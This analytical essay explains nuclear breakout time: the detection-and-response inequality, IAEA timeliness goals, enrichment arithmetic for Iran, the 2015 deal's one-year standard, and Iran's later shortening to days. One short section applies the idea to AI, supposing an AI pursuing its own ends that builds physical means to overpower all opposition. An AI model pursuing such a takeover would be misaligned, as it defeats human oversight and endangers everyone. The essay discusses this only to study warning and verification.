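# Breakout time as a measure of warning before a decisive capability

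## What breakout time measures and what it leaves out

Breakout time is the interval between a decision to build a weapon and the moment the builder has it, or has the material for it. The term is best known from the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, where it means the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Governments care about breakout time because they want to know how long defenders would have before an adversary holds something they can no longer counter. The same question comes up wherever one side might cheat on a treaty, rearm or build in secret, and some analysts now ask it about artificial intelligence. Breakout time is only part of the answer, because it measures how long the adversary would take but not how soon anyone would notice or how long they would then need to respond.

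### From treaty limits to Iran

"Breakout" entered nuclear politics through Cold War arms control, where it meant a sudden escape from treaty limits. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against missiles. The CIA (1982) could not tell whether Moscow was preparing to exceed the 100 launchers the treaty allowed, but judged that the Soviets were steadily improving their ability to build a wider defence if they chose to. Analysts estimating a breakout can usually see a state's capacity but not its intention. The word had reached newspapers by the middle of the decade, though in January 1986 the article *Reagan's brolly; Gorbachev's Galoshes* still introduced it as the "so-called break-out". The article described a fear that Soviet leaders with a national missile defence might think they could attack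 without effective retaliation.

Much of this talk concerned one large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outward, and this one stood deep inland. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* (1988) explained that radars take longer to build than any other part of a missile defence, so a new one could be the first sign of an illegal network. In a 1988 paper for President Reagan, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, National Security Council staff argued that the ban on such radars provided years of warning, and that the construction already complete at Krasnoyarsk had used up some of that time.

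Civil nuclear power raised a similar problem in the 1970s, known as "timely warning". A state could lawfully hold plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the outside world might learn that some was missing only after it had gone into a bomb. The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 therefore made timely warning the foremost consideration in US decisions on requests to reprocess American-supplied fuel. Timely warning meant that the United States could learn of a diversion well before the diverter could turn the material into an explosive. International inspectors used a similar standard, "timely detection". *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) recounts that a group of technical experts gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) its first figures for timely detection in 1977.

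Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute distinguishes two senses of "breakout" in the Iran debate. In the legal sense, a state breaks out when it abandons its commitments under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the technical sense, it breaks out when it reaches a weapons capability before diplomacy or force can stop it. Technical breakout therefore depends on both how fast the state can build and how fast others can stop it. The figure that officials and journalists usually quote, the time needed to produce one bomb's worth of uranium, measures only the state's speed.

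### The clock in general form

To run such a clock, an analyst needs a start, a finish line and a rate of progress. The start is the decision to build. The finish line is whatever point the analyst chooses to stop at, such as one bomb's worth of material, a working device or a usable arsenal. If the builder needs a quantity Q, already holds S and adds r every month, breakout time is

T = (Q − S) / r.

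The breakout time T is shorter if the stock is larger, the rate is faster, or the analyst chooses a smaller required quantity Q. Dividing by the rate works only if the rate is steady, so it fails for things that grow by doubling, such as robots that build robots.

Two more quantities belong to the defenders. Detection delay, D, runs from the start of the breakout until they know of it. Response delay, L, is the time they then need to decide and to act with effect. Warning time is what remains of the breakout time once they know, T − D, and they can act in time only if L fits inside it:

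D + L < T.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) proves a version of this inequality for an AI pause between two countries. If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader that has halted stays ahead only if the two delays add up to less than the follower's catch-up time, or if the pause ends sooner anyway. Gan calls T − L the response window, the period within which defenders must detect a breakout to respond in time.

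Suppose the breakout time T is 12 months and defenders need four months to agree on a response and carry it out. If the builder starts openly, the defenders know within half a month. Warning time is then 11.5 months, and their response takes effect with 7.5 months to spare. Now suppose the builder hides the work for nine months. Warning time drops to three months, and the response takes effect in month 13, after the builder has the capability. Breakout time is 12 months in both cases, but the defenders can respond in time only if the builder starts openly.

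The wide spread between those detection delays is plausible. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, estimated both ends for Iran in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, shortly before the 2015 nuclear agreement. Inspectors would notice an open violation within two weeks at most, and the agency's Board of Governors would need another week or two to take any formal step. If Iran concealed the work, environmental samples would take at least two months to analyse, and a second round with Iran's explanations would take at least another month. These figures assume that inspectors sample in the right place. Heinonen advised treating the breakout time that an agreement must secure as the sum of detection time and action time, which means working out D and L before choosing T.

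Responding to a breakout can take years. In the 1980s the Heritage Foundation's *While Opposing Reagan's SDI, Moscow Pushes Its Own Star Wars*, an advocacy paper for American missile defence, described a Soviet breakout that would leave the United States unable to build its own defence for a number of years. If that had been right, and a matching defence had been the only answer, detecting the breakout on its first day would have helped very little.

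Estimates of breakout time are less certain than they look. Henderson points out that the usual calculations assume machines run perfectly, which is unlikely even without sabotage, so the estimates tend to be too short. Undeclared machines cause the opposite error, since leaving them out of the calculation makes the estimate too long.

### The IAEA's figures

The IAEA has its own version of this measure, with an endpoint defined by weight. Its 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. These amounts allow for processing losses and are not critical masses.

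The IAEA glossary also gives a conversion time for each kind of material, which is the time a state would need to turn it into the finished metal parts of a bomb. An earlier edition pairs conversion times with timeliness goals, which are target times for detecting a diversion. These goals determine how often inspectors visit.

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
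| The same in fresh compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that the workshops exist, that the builder has rehearsed the processes with dummy materials, and that the non-nuclear parts are finished and tested. They exclude transport and final assembly.

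The table fits poorly with the inequality. The earlier glossary held that detection time should roughly match conversion time, but if D equals T, then T − D is zero and no time remains for a response. For metal the goal is looser still, allowing a month for detection when conversion takes 7 to 10 days. Cochran, who worked on nuclear weapons policy at the Natural Resources Defense Council, made this objection in 2005. He thought 7 to 10 days was realistic because, by his reconstruction of production and shipping dates, Los Alamos had made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But neither ten days nor a month would be long enough for the IAEA's staff to report to the Board and the Board to report to the Security Council, let alone leave time for diplomacy. He added that inspections were less frequent than the goals implied.

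Cochran's arithmetic seems to me hard to refute for the prepared builder whom the IAEA itself assumes, though a less prepared builder would need longer than the table allows. In fairness, the experts of 1977 offered their numbers as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. Safeguards are also meant to deter, and a state that expects to be caught may never start, whether or not anyone could have stopped it.

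The amount of material needed for a bomb is also disputed. Cochran and colleagues argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too large. They estimated that a 20-kiloton bomb takes between 5 and 16 kg of highly enriched uranium, depending on the builder's skill. If a builder starts with no stock and produces material at a steady rate, needing one-eighth as much would cut the breakout time to one-eighth.

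### The test for START

By then, American arms controllers had developed a test that accounts for the time needed to respond. They worked it out around START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that Washington and Moscow negotiated through the 1980s. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990), a study for Congress, separated three tasks that people often group together as "verification": collecting information about Soviet forces, judging whether those forces complied with the treaty, and deciding what to do about a suspected or confirmed violation. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* gives the standard for the whole process, which is that the United States can detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. This is the same condition as D + L < T. Here T is the time until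 cheating matters militarily, so a small violation that inspectors miss need not make the treaty fail.

The study also listed ways the treaty's terms would make it easier to prepare for a breakout. The draft left the production and storage of some missiles unlimited, and some missiles would carry fewer warheads than the Soviets had tested them with, so Moscow could lawfully hold much of what it needed for a quick expansion. The United States could keep factories able to build beyond the limits, which would shorten L. It could also deploy mobile missiles that would survive a large first strike, so the Soviets would need a bigger breakout to gain anything. A defender can raise the size of the breakout needed in this way without knowing whether anyone is cheating.

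The Krasnoyarsk radar shows that a government can detect a violation years before it decides how to respond. The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* (1985) credited the ABM Treaty with making cheating apparent long before it became militarily significant, but added that someone still had to redress the violation. Three years later, Reagan's advisers were still split over whether to call the radar a "material breach", and no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty. By then the Soviet Union had claimed to have stopped work on the radar, and some evidence supported the claim, so the episode is a poor guide to how quickly Washington would have responded to a real breakout attempt.

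### Secret sites and unfinished bombs

Most published breakout times estimate how quickly a state could produce weapons-grade uranium at declared sites, which inspectors know about. Sneak-out means building at secret sites instead. Heinonen described one variant in which Iran would run an entire hidden chain from mine to enrichment plant, and another in which it would make low-enriched uranium openly and enrich it to weapons grade at a small undeclared plant. He also warned of "creep-out", where a state gradually moves past a limit.

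A secret centrifuge plant is hard to find. Cochran quotes the physicist Marvin Miller's estimate that a plant able to make 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year would cover about 500 square metres, roughly two tennis courts, and draw less than 100 kilowatts. The machines run under high vacuum, so a leak mostly lets air in, and little uranium escapes for anyone to sample. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) reports that Iraq's extensive covert weapons programme, parts of which were close to research that the IAEA was inspecting, came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. In such a case, D can easily be longer than T. Outsiders do not know when the project started, and a T calculated from declared machines does not apply to it.

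The usual definition of breakout time excludes weaponization, the work of turning weapons-grade material into a device and fitting it to a missile or aircraft. Henderson reports estimates of weaponization time for Iran that range from two years to almost nothing, with the low end based on the possibility that Iran had already done most of the work. A practical argument for leaving weaponization out is that an enrichment plant stays where it is, while 25 kg of uranium fits in a car and the remaining steps need only workshops that outsiders may never locate. The months spent on weaponization count as warning only if defenders can still find something to act against.

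### Decisive capability

Applying breakout time to artificial intelligence also requires choosing an endpoint, and here there is much less to go on. In this case, an AI directs what the actor builds, whether the AI serves a government or a company or pursues its own ends. Defenders would fear decisive capability, meaning physical means sufficient to overpower or disable all opposition. A clever plan or a lead in software would not count until it had produced those means.

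The closest equivalent to a decisive capability in the nuclear literature comes from debates about abolishing nuclear weapons. The Global Security Institute's *Glossary* defines breakout in that context as cheating by an aggressor that then imposes its will on the world as the only nuclear power. A handful of bombs might make that possible in a disarmed world, but not against a country with thousands. Whether a capability is decisive therefore depends on what everyone else has, and the threshold changes as they arm or disarm. A significant quantity is simpler because people can weigh the material, even if they disagree about whether 25 kg is the right figure.

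There is no agreed threshold at which an AI-directed buildup becomes decisive. It might be a number of robots, a stock of weapons, control of certain factories, or some combination of these, and each choice would give a different breakout time. Gan's model therefore has to assume a threshold, expressed as the lead in AI development that would make a breakout decisive. For two equally matched countries, raising that lead from 12 to 18 months of full-speed progress moves the last date at which a pause can hold from month 12.4 to month 22.8.

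## Iran and the one-year standard of the 2015 nuclear agreement

The negotiators who dealt with Iran agreed that breakout meant producing one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium, but argued about how long Iran should need to do it. In the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were the European Union and the P5+1 (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China). A few months earlier, the White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* had put Iran's breakout time at two to three months and promised to extend it to at least a year, for at least ten years. Both figures can be checked with simple arithmetic, which is useful because much of the dispute over the agreement was about the inputs.

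### Separative work

Natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235, and almost all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. A bomb needs about 90% uranium-235. To raise that share, Iran turns uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feeds it into centrifuges, which are cylinders spinning at very high speed. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, so each centrifuge can split the gas into one stream slightly richer in uranium-235 (the product) and another slightly poorer (the tails). One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers connect many in a cascade, where each stage enriches the product of the stage before.

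A centrifuge can enrich a lot of gas slightly or a little gas a lot, as Barzashka and Oelrich, in *Separation Theory*, explain, so neither the quantity nor the level of enrichment is enough to describe how much a machine has done. The physicist Paul Dirac dealt with this in 1941 by giving each kilogram of material a value that depends only on its concentration of uranium-235, x:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

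The value is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the material approaches purity in either of them. Separative work is the value of everything that comes out of the plant minus the value of what went in. For a mass of feed F, product P and tails W, with concentrations xF, xP and xW,

S = P·V(xP) + W·V(xW) − F·V(xF).

The result, S, is measured in separative work units (SWU). According to MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), S is proportional to the total flow of material inside an ideal cascade, and so to the energy and equipment required. An analyst can therefore calculate how many years enrichment would take by dividing S by the separative work the centrifuges do in a year.

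The masses follow from the fact that no uranium disappears. Total uranium balances, F = P + W, and so does uranium-235, F·xF = P·xP + W·xW. Together these give

F / P = (xP − xW) / (xF − xW).

Take natural uranium as the feed, 90% as the product and tails of 0.3%. Then F/P is 0.897 / 0.00411, or about 218, so the plant takes in 218 kg of natural uranium for each kilogram of product and discards 217 kg. The three values are V(0.90) = 1.758, V(0.003) = 5.771 and V(0.00711) = 4.869, and the work for each kilogram of product is

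1.758 + (217.2 × 5.771) − (218.2 × 4.869) ≈ 193 SWU.

One significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, the amount in 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. Producing it takes about six tonnes of natural uranium and about 5,360 SWU, the same figure Barzashka and Oelrich give.

### From work to months

The agreement let Iran enrich with 5,060 of its first-generation centrifuges, the IR-1. If each does 1 separative work unit (SWU) a year, together they would take 12.7 months to do 5,360 SWU.

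Iran could also keep 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67%, which shortens the breakout time. Uranium makes up 67.6% of the gas by weight, so the stock holds about 203 kg of uranium. Enriching that to 90% yields 7.6 kg and takes only 526 SWU. The remaining 20.2 kg has to come from natural uranium, which takes about 3,890 SWU more. The total is about 4,420 SWU, for a breakout time of 10.5 months.

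That is a little short of the promised year, but the uncertainty in the IR-1's output was larger than the gap. Heinonen's Washington Institute fact sheet put the average at between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. At 0.75, the same calculation gives 14 months. Iran would also have lost time rearranging its cascades, but a builder with plenty of uranium can save time by leaving more uranium-235 in the tails. Raising the tails from 0.3% to 0.4% cuts the work from 193 to 170 SWU per kilogram. "About a year" is a fair description of this range if it isn't read as accurate to the month.

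American officials had better evidence about Iran's IR-1 centrifuges than most outsiders did. The United States had its own cascade of IR-1s, on which it tested its assumptions, according to a 2015 New York Times report cited in the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020).

The result depends heavily on the material Iran starts from:

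| Starting material | Tails | Uranium needed for one bomb | Work left | Time on 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.711% | 0.3% | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | 12.7 months |
| 3.67% | 0.3% | 740 kg | 1,920 SWU | 4.5 months |
| 20% | 0.3% | 126 kg | 510 SWU | 5 weeks |
| 60% | 20% | 49 kg | 62 SWU | 4.5 days |

Iran began making 60% material only after the agreement had started to break down. A builder with ample 60% material would have little reason to strip the tails further, so the calculation leaves them at 20%. The work is then 1.758 + (0.75 × 0.832) − (1.75 × 0.081), or 2.24 SWU per kilogram. A whole bomb takes 62 SWU, little more than 1% of the work from natural uranium. Rearranging the cascades could easily take longer than the enrichment itself.

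Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early because most of the uranium-238 is removed early. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 3.67% enrichment there are 26, at 20% there are four, and at 60% there is less than one. A state that has made enough 3.67% reactor fuel to enrich further into material for a bomb has already done 64% of the enrichment work.

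### How the limits lengthened the time

Before the agreement Iran was running about 10,000 IR-1s. Graham Allison and Gary Samore of Harvard, in the Belfer Center's *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw*, put its stock of low-enriched uranium at six bombs' worth. Iran could therefore have started from 3.67% material. Dividing 1,920 SWU by 10,000 gives 2.3 months, which is inside the official range of two to three. The same arithmetic separates the effects of the two main limits:

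| IR-1s running | Stock at 3.67% | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | More than one bomb's worth | 2.3 months |
| 5,060 | More than one bomb's worth | 4.5 months |
| 10,000 | 300 kg of gas | 5.3 months |
| 5,060 | 300 kg of gas | 10.5 months |

Each limit roughly doubles breakout time, and only the two together bring it near a year. This is why Richard Nephew, a former member of the American negotiating team, stressed the combination in *Based on breakout timelines, the world is better off*, published by Brookings.

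The stockpile limit would have meant little without the cap on enrichment level. If Iran could have held its 300 kg at 20% instead of 3.67%, it would have had more than enough material for a bomb and could have finished the enrichment in about five weeks. An interim deal in November 2013 had already removed most of this danger by requiring Iran to stop enriching to 20% and to dilute or convert its existing 20% stockpile. Greg Thielmann and Robert Wright, in Slate's *The Trouble With "Breakout Capacity"* (2014), credited that deal with roughly doubling the breakout time.

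Iran also had thousands of centrifuges installed but not running. Heinonen calculated that if it switched on all of its roughly 18,000 IR-1s, it could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb from low-enriched gas in four to six weeks. It also had 1,000 of a newer type, the IR-2m, which he rated at 5 SWU a year each. Together these could do nearly as much work as the 5,060 IR-1s that the agreement allowed Iran to use. The agreement required Iran to store the surplus machines under continuous IAEA monitoring. It also barred enrichment for 15 years at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, and required Iran to redesign its reactor at Arak so that it would not produce weapons-grade plutonium.

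### Why a year

The Obama administration arrived at the one-year standard gradually. *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (Common Dreams, 2014) quotes Robert Einhorn, a senior State Department adviser on nonproliferation until 2013, as expecting limits that would ensure "a minimum of 6 to 12 months". *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?* (Chin and Lincy, 2015) traces the first prominent mention of a full year to an interview with Samore in January 2014, soon after he left the White House. He presented it as a compromise the administration would "settle for". By October 2014 Secretary of State John Kerry was calling a minimum of a year the standard for the talks, and early in 2015 the British foreign secretary described it as the six powers' "key red line".

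Chin and Lincy write that a one-year breakout time was meant to be long enough to detect a violation, impose new sanctions and, if those failed, attack before Iran had enough uranium for a bomb. They found no clear rationale for choosing exactly one year. Samore gave a political explanation, that the administration needed a one-year breakout time "to sell the deal to Congress and U.S. allies". The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) quoted him in its criticism of the administration.

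Samore had originally spoken of "a year's advance notice", which is warning time (T − D), but the calculation gives the full breakout time T. The difference between the two is small at the declared plants. Michael Eisenstadt, writing for the Washington Institute (2015), agreed with Heinonen that inspectors would notice a breakout there within two weeks, which would leave at least eleven months of warning.

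Whether eleven months is enough depends on how the defenders intend to use the time. *The Iran Time Bomb*, a Washington Post article by former CIA director Michael Hayden, Heinonen and the Iran scholar Ray Takeyh (republished by the research centre Derasat), argues that it might not be enough. American intelligence agencies and laboratories might take months to satisfy themselves that a violation had occurred. The IAEA would then have to negotiate with Iran over access, which could also take months. The Security Council would need at least a few more months to agree on a response, and new sanctions would begin to hurt only after that. On this account, L alone could use up the year.

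The administration's answer was "snapback". Antony Blinken, then deputy secretary of state, said in remarks collected by The Iran Primer that the agreement would suspend sanctions rather than end them, so that they could return automatically if Iran violated it. Snapback shortens the time needed to decide on sanctions, but not the time they take to work. Robert Goldston, a Princeton physicist whom Chin and Lincy cite, thought it "illusory" to expect any sanctions to change Iran's mind within a year once it had decided to break out openly. Chin and Lincy concluded that the one-year standard rested on the threat of force, whether or not its supporters admitted it.

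If the response is force, though, a year looks longer than necessary. Thielmann and Wright pointed out that the United States and Israel must already have had plans for bombing the plants and could start within weeks, perhaps days. They doubted that lengthening breakout time from two months to six would much affect Iran's ability to cheat with impunity. Crisis Group went further in *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015), finding little practical difference between six, 12 and 24 months. Paul Pillar, a former CIA analyst, called breakout time "immaterial" as long as inspectors would immediately catch any cheating at the permitted sites.

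A government prepared to bomb on clear evidence could have managed with much less than a year's warning, while one relying on sanctions would probably have needed more. The extra months allowed time to check the evidence, gather allies and threaten Iran before attacking it. FPRI doubted that this was worth much, because it saw no reason to expect diplomacy to succeed while Iran was rushing toward a bomb. It suggested that Iran might be more reluctant to start if it believed Washington would have no choice but to strike promptly. That may be right, but it depends on Iran believing the threat, and Iran might not, because, as Hayden and his co-authors noted, the United States had never used force in response to a violation of an arms-control agreement.

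### Spare machines and smaller bombs

Analysts also disagreed about whether the breakout time under the deal would actually be a year. In June 2015 Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, argued in the New York Times that it would be about three months, because Iran would bring its stored centrifuges back into use, could turn solid enriched uranium back into gas, and could make a bomb with less material than the official calculation assumed. Allison and Samore replied to him, as did Nephew in Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*.

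Nephew agreed that Iran would want to use its stored centrifuges but thought it could not do so quickly. Centrifuges need careful installation and balancing, and they tend to break if engineers rush. Iran had installed slightly more than 5,000 in the year to November 2012 and another 6,000 in the following year, both far below the roughly 13,000 it would have in storage. Inspectors would also see Iran removing the seals.

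Reinstallation still affects the breakout time. If Iran added 500 machines a month, its average over the faster of those two years, and each one worked properly from the start, the breakout time would fall from 10.5 months to about seven and a half. These assumptions favour Iran, and the result is still far from Kuperman's three months, but it means the promised year depended partly on stored machines staying out of use. FPRI reported that analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a Washington research group, could not think of any way to disable the machines that would take more than six months to reverse.

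Kuperman wanted Iran to destroy its spare centrifuges. Nephew thought this would be the worst possible demand, because Iran would then insist on keeping a factory to replace centrifuges as they wore out. A lawful factory would make it harder for intelligence agencies to spot centrifuges on their way to a secret plant.

When Kuperman wrote, only summaries of the framework were public, and they did not make clear whether the 300 kg limit covered uranium in solid form. Nephew inferred that it did, since the American summary mentioned 10,000 kg and Iran had never held that much as gas alone. The final text confirmed this by limiting Iran to 300 kg of hexafluoride "or the equivalent in other chemical forms", with exceptions for certain reactor fuel.

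Kuperman's argument about smaller bombs is harder to dismiss, and Nephew himself called it the most salient of the three. Kuperman cited the Natural Resources Defense Council's work to argue that 29 pounds of material, or about 13 kg, would be enough for a weapon approaching the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Halving the requirement cuts the time by much more than half, because the permitted stockpile already covers more than half of the smaller amount. Iran would need about 1,590 SWU, which 5,060 IR-1s could do in less than four months. That is close to Kuperman's breakout estimate, even without spare machines or hidden uranium.

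Nephew and his allies answered that Iran would be building its first bomb and would want to be sure it worked. Allison and Samore said experts agreed that a first bomb would take more material than an experienced builder needs. This is a reasonable guess about what Iran would prefer, but it is a weaker basis for a guaranteed minimum, since a desperate government might accept a riskier design.

### One bomb or an arsenal

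Other critics thought the official definition made Iran look closer to a weapon than it was, because it leaves out weaponization, which begins with turning the enriched gas into powder and the powder into a metal core. The White House's *JCPOA What You Need to Know* described a "separate" timeline of at least a year for building a warhead. Crisis Group estimated six to 18 months. Thielmann and Wright noted that eight of the nine nuclear-armed states had openly tested a weapon before deploying one, and that a test would use up Iran's first bomb.

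In the *Slate* article they called the time needed for a deliverable weapon the "effective breakout time" and put it at about a year or longer, even when the conventional figure was only two months. A few months later Thielmann (2014), writing alone for the Arms Control Association, redefined effective breakout as the time needed to build a credible nuclear arsenal. The change makes a large difference, because under the agreement's limits Iran would have needed about 23 months to produce enough material for two bombs, not counting the time to build the weapons. The stockpile could give it a head start only once.

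Thielmann wanted negotiators to pay less attention to the number of centrifuges and more to inspection. The Iran Primer's *Iran's Effective Breakout* summarises his aim as an agreement that would let Iran say it had protected its civil programme while making a breakout too risky to consider seriously.

Nephew defended the official measure but agreed with much of this. He thought a dash for one bomb would be mad, because a state with a single crude bomb invites attack and has no second weapon to deter it. He valued breakout time mainly because it gave negotiators a number for comparing possible deals. The comparison works even if no state would ever dash for one bomb, because changes to the centrifuges and uranium stocks move the time to one bomb and the time to five in the same direction.

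Thielmann and Wright still accepted the practical argument for leaving weaponization out of breakout time, which is that defenders know where the enrichment plants are. Effective breakout, which includes weaponization, is a better estimate of when Iran would have a usable deterrent, but the best opportunity to stop Iran from getting one may have passed long before then.

FPRI used the same term but recommended the opposite policy. In an early 2015 essay, under the heading "There is No Clock", it argued that Iran's effective breakout time depends on how certain the Iranians want to be of getting a working weapon. Two bombs would be enough if Iran tested one successfully. But North Korea, it said, had failed two tests in a row, and even enough material for three bombs might leave Iran gambling. Outsiders cannot work out how much certainty Iran wants by counting centrifuges. FPRI concluded that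 the administration was exaggerating how close Iran was to a bomb in order to justify a weak deal, and that there was still time to deny Iran any realistic chance of a successful breakout.

Its next objection concerned the stockpile limit. To stay under 300 kg, Iran had to keep getting rid of enriched uranium as it produced more. FPRI, drawing on David Albright of ISIS, suggested that Iran might begin a breakout by pretending its conversion plant had broken down or a shipment was late. At 1 SWU a year each, 5,060 IR-1s make about 134 kg of low-enriched hexafluoride a month. After six months of such delays, the stock would reach roughly 1,100 kg, enough for one bomb, and Iran could finish the breakout in another four and a half months.

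The two periods add up to the same 10.5 months as before, because the machines have the same work to do either way. The advantage for Iran is that governments might spend the first six months arguing about whether a late shipment was a breakout. Inspectors would know the size of the stock throughout, so this kind of delay would come from the governments that receive their reports. Hayden, Heinonen and Takeyh likewise expected creep-out, in steps too small to provoke a crisis.

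FPRI also thought the official calculation was based on the wrong plant. It argued that if Iran expected others to resist a breakout, it would have to carry it out under the mountain at Fordow, because enemies could bomb Natanz, where the agreement concentrated all enrichment. The dangerous moment at Fordow would be when Iran reinstalled the centrifuges, because once they were running underground it could take its time. The final agreement partly addressed this concern. It kept nuclear material out of Fordow for 15 years, but the site stayed open with 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges, none of them enriching uranium.

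Experts disagreed about Fordow's breakout time. FPRI reports that in late 2009 Albright estimated a full set of 3,000 IR-1s using natural uranium would need about a year, while Oelrich and Barzashka estimated four years. At 1 SWU per machine, the formula gives 21 months. This fourfold disagreement about a known number of machines supports Crisis Group's complaint that experts estimate breakout time rather than measure it. By 2015, however, several more years of IAEA reports had reduced the uncertainty about the IR-1.

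Crisis Group observed that, by the conventional measure, Iran's breakout time had been under six months for four years, and Iran had not attempted to break out. This is good evidence that a short breakout time does not by itself cause a breakout, but weaker evidence that a short breakout time is safe, since Iran may have held back because it expected to be caught.

### Secret plants and the supply chain

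Many of the same critics believed that Iran would never use its declared plants for a bomb. In *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?*, Acton (2014) listed the six countries that the IAEA had found in violation of their commitments: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria. All had worked in secret rather than openly diverting material that inspectors were watching. American intelligence also thought Iran was more likely to use secret plants than declared ones. Acton therefore advised Washington to make concessions on centrifuge numbers in return for more intrusive inspections, such as taking environmental samples in any publicly accessible place and interviewing scientists without minders.

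The historical record is a little less one-sided than Acton's list. Eisenstadt pointed out that Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea had all made weapons-usable material at known sites, but he still considered secret plants the greater threat to the agreement. The United States learned of Natanz and Fordow several years after work on each began, though several years before either was operating. It found out about the reactor North Korea was building in Syria only when the reactor was close to completion.

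The agreement dealt with secret plants through inspections of the supply chain. A hidden enrichment plant needs centrifuges and uranium, about six tonnes for one bomb if it starts from natural uranium. Iran agreed to 25 years of IAEA monitoring of all the ore concentrate it produced, and 20 years of monitoring of its centrifuge rotors and bellows, the moving parts that are hardest to make. Purchases of sensitive equipment from abroad would need approval through a dedicated channel. Iran would also apply the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, including to suspicious undeclared sites.

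Under this arrangement, inspectors can discover that something is wrong without finding the plant. A senior American official told reporters that inspectors would be able to notice discrepancies in the accounting, such as ore that left a mill and never arrived at the next stage, and then look for the site. Iran could avoid this only by secretly duplicating the whole chain, from the mine to the centrifuge workshop, and inspectors or spies might find any of the extra facilities. Nephew preferred stored centrifuges to destroyed ones for the same reason. If Iran can replace broken machines from storage, it has no innocent reason to make new rotors.

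Eisenstadt agreed that Iran would find it very hard to build secret plants while these measures were in force, provided it honoured them. He was not confident that it would, because Iranian officials were already saying that inspectors could not enter military sites. Iran might also buy uranium or a finished weapon from North Korea, which would bypass the monitored supply chain. And the agreement permitted some research on more efficient centrifuges, which would make a smaller secret plant possible.

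The measures were also due to expire at different times. Iran could begin to install better machines after ten years, and the stockpile limit would end after 15. Nephew expected the breakout time at declared plants to shrink after 2030. Inspections of rotors would continue for another five years and inspections of ore for another ten. During that period the agreement would no longer do much to slow a breakout, so it would rely on detecting one early.

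## Iran from 2019 to 2026, when breakout time fell to weeks

The breakout time at Iran's declared plants began to shrink in 2019, about eleven years sooner than Nephew had expected. President Trump had taken the United States out of the agreement in May 2018 and brought back sanctions. Iran kept to the agreement's limits for another year, and in January 2019 Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, still put its breakout time at about 12 months. From May 2019 Iran exceeded the limits one by one. By 2025 the American estimate had fallen to less than a week, though Iran had not built a bomb.

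### From a year to less than a week

The Arms Control Association reports that by June 2020 Iran was enriching uranium to 4.5% with more than 6,100 IR-1 centrifuges and several hundred newer machines, and held 1,088 kg of uranium enriched to between 2% and 4.5%. The association put estimates of Iran's breakout time at three to six months.

Breakout time fell mostly because Iran had stockpiled enough low-enriched uranium to make a bomb without using any natural uranium. Starting from uranium enriched to 3.67%, 6,100 IR-1 centrifuges could finish the enrichment in 3.8 months. Newer centrifuges would have shortened that time, though outsiders had little data on how well they worked. The part of the stockpile enriched to only 2% would have lengthened it.

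Iran then began enriching to 20% and later to 60%, which shortened breakout time much more than adding machines did. Enriching enough 60% uranium for one bomb takes only about 62 SWU. In September 2023 the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran could do this in 12 days with three or four cascades. The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (2023) reports that the institute thought that if Iran also fed its 20% stock into most of its other cascades, it could have enough for six bombs within a month, one more than in May.

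Performing 62 SWU of enrichment in 12 days takes a capacity of about 1,900 SWU a year, well under half of what the agreement had allowed Iran to operate. Returning to 5,060 IR-1s would therefore have left the breakout time at a few days unless Iran also gave up its 60% enriched uranium. By May 2025, the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran would probably need less than a week to break out, according to the website Legis1.

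Just before the bombing of June 2025, Iran's breakout time was only a few days. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* gives the IAEA's estimate that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched from 20% upward, so Iran already held more than ten significant quantities. Breakout time was above zero only because, in the Iran debate, it means the time needed to produce uranium enriched to 90%.

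### Uranium, a bomb or a missile

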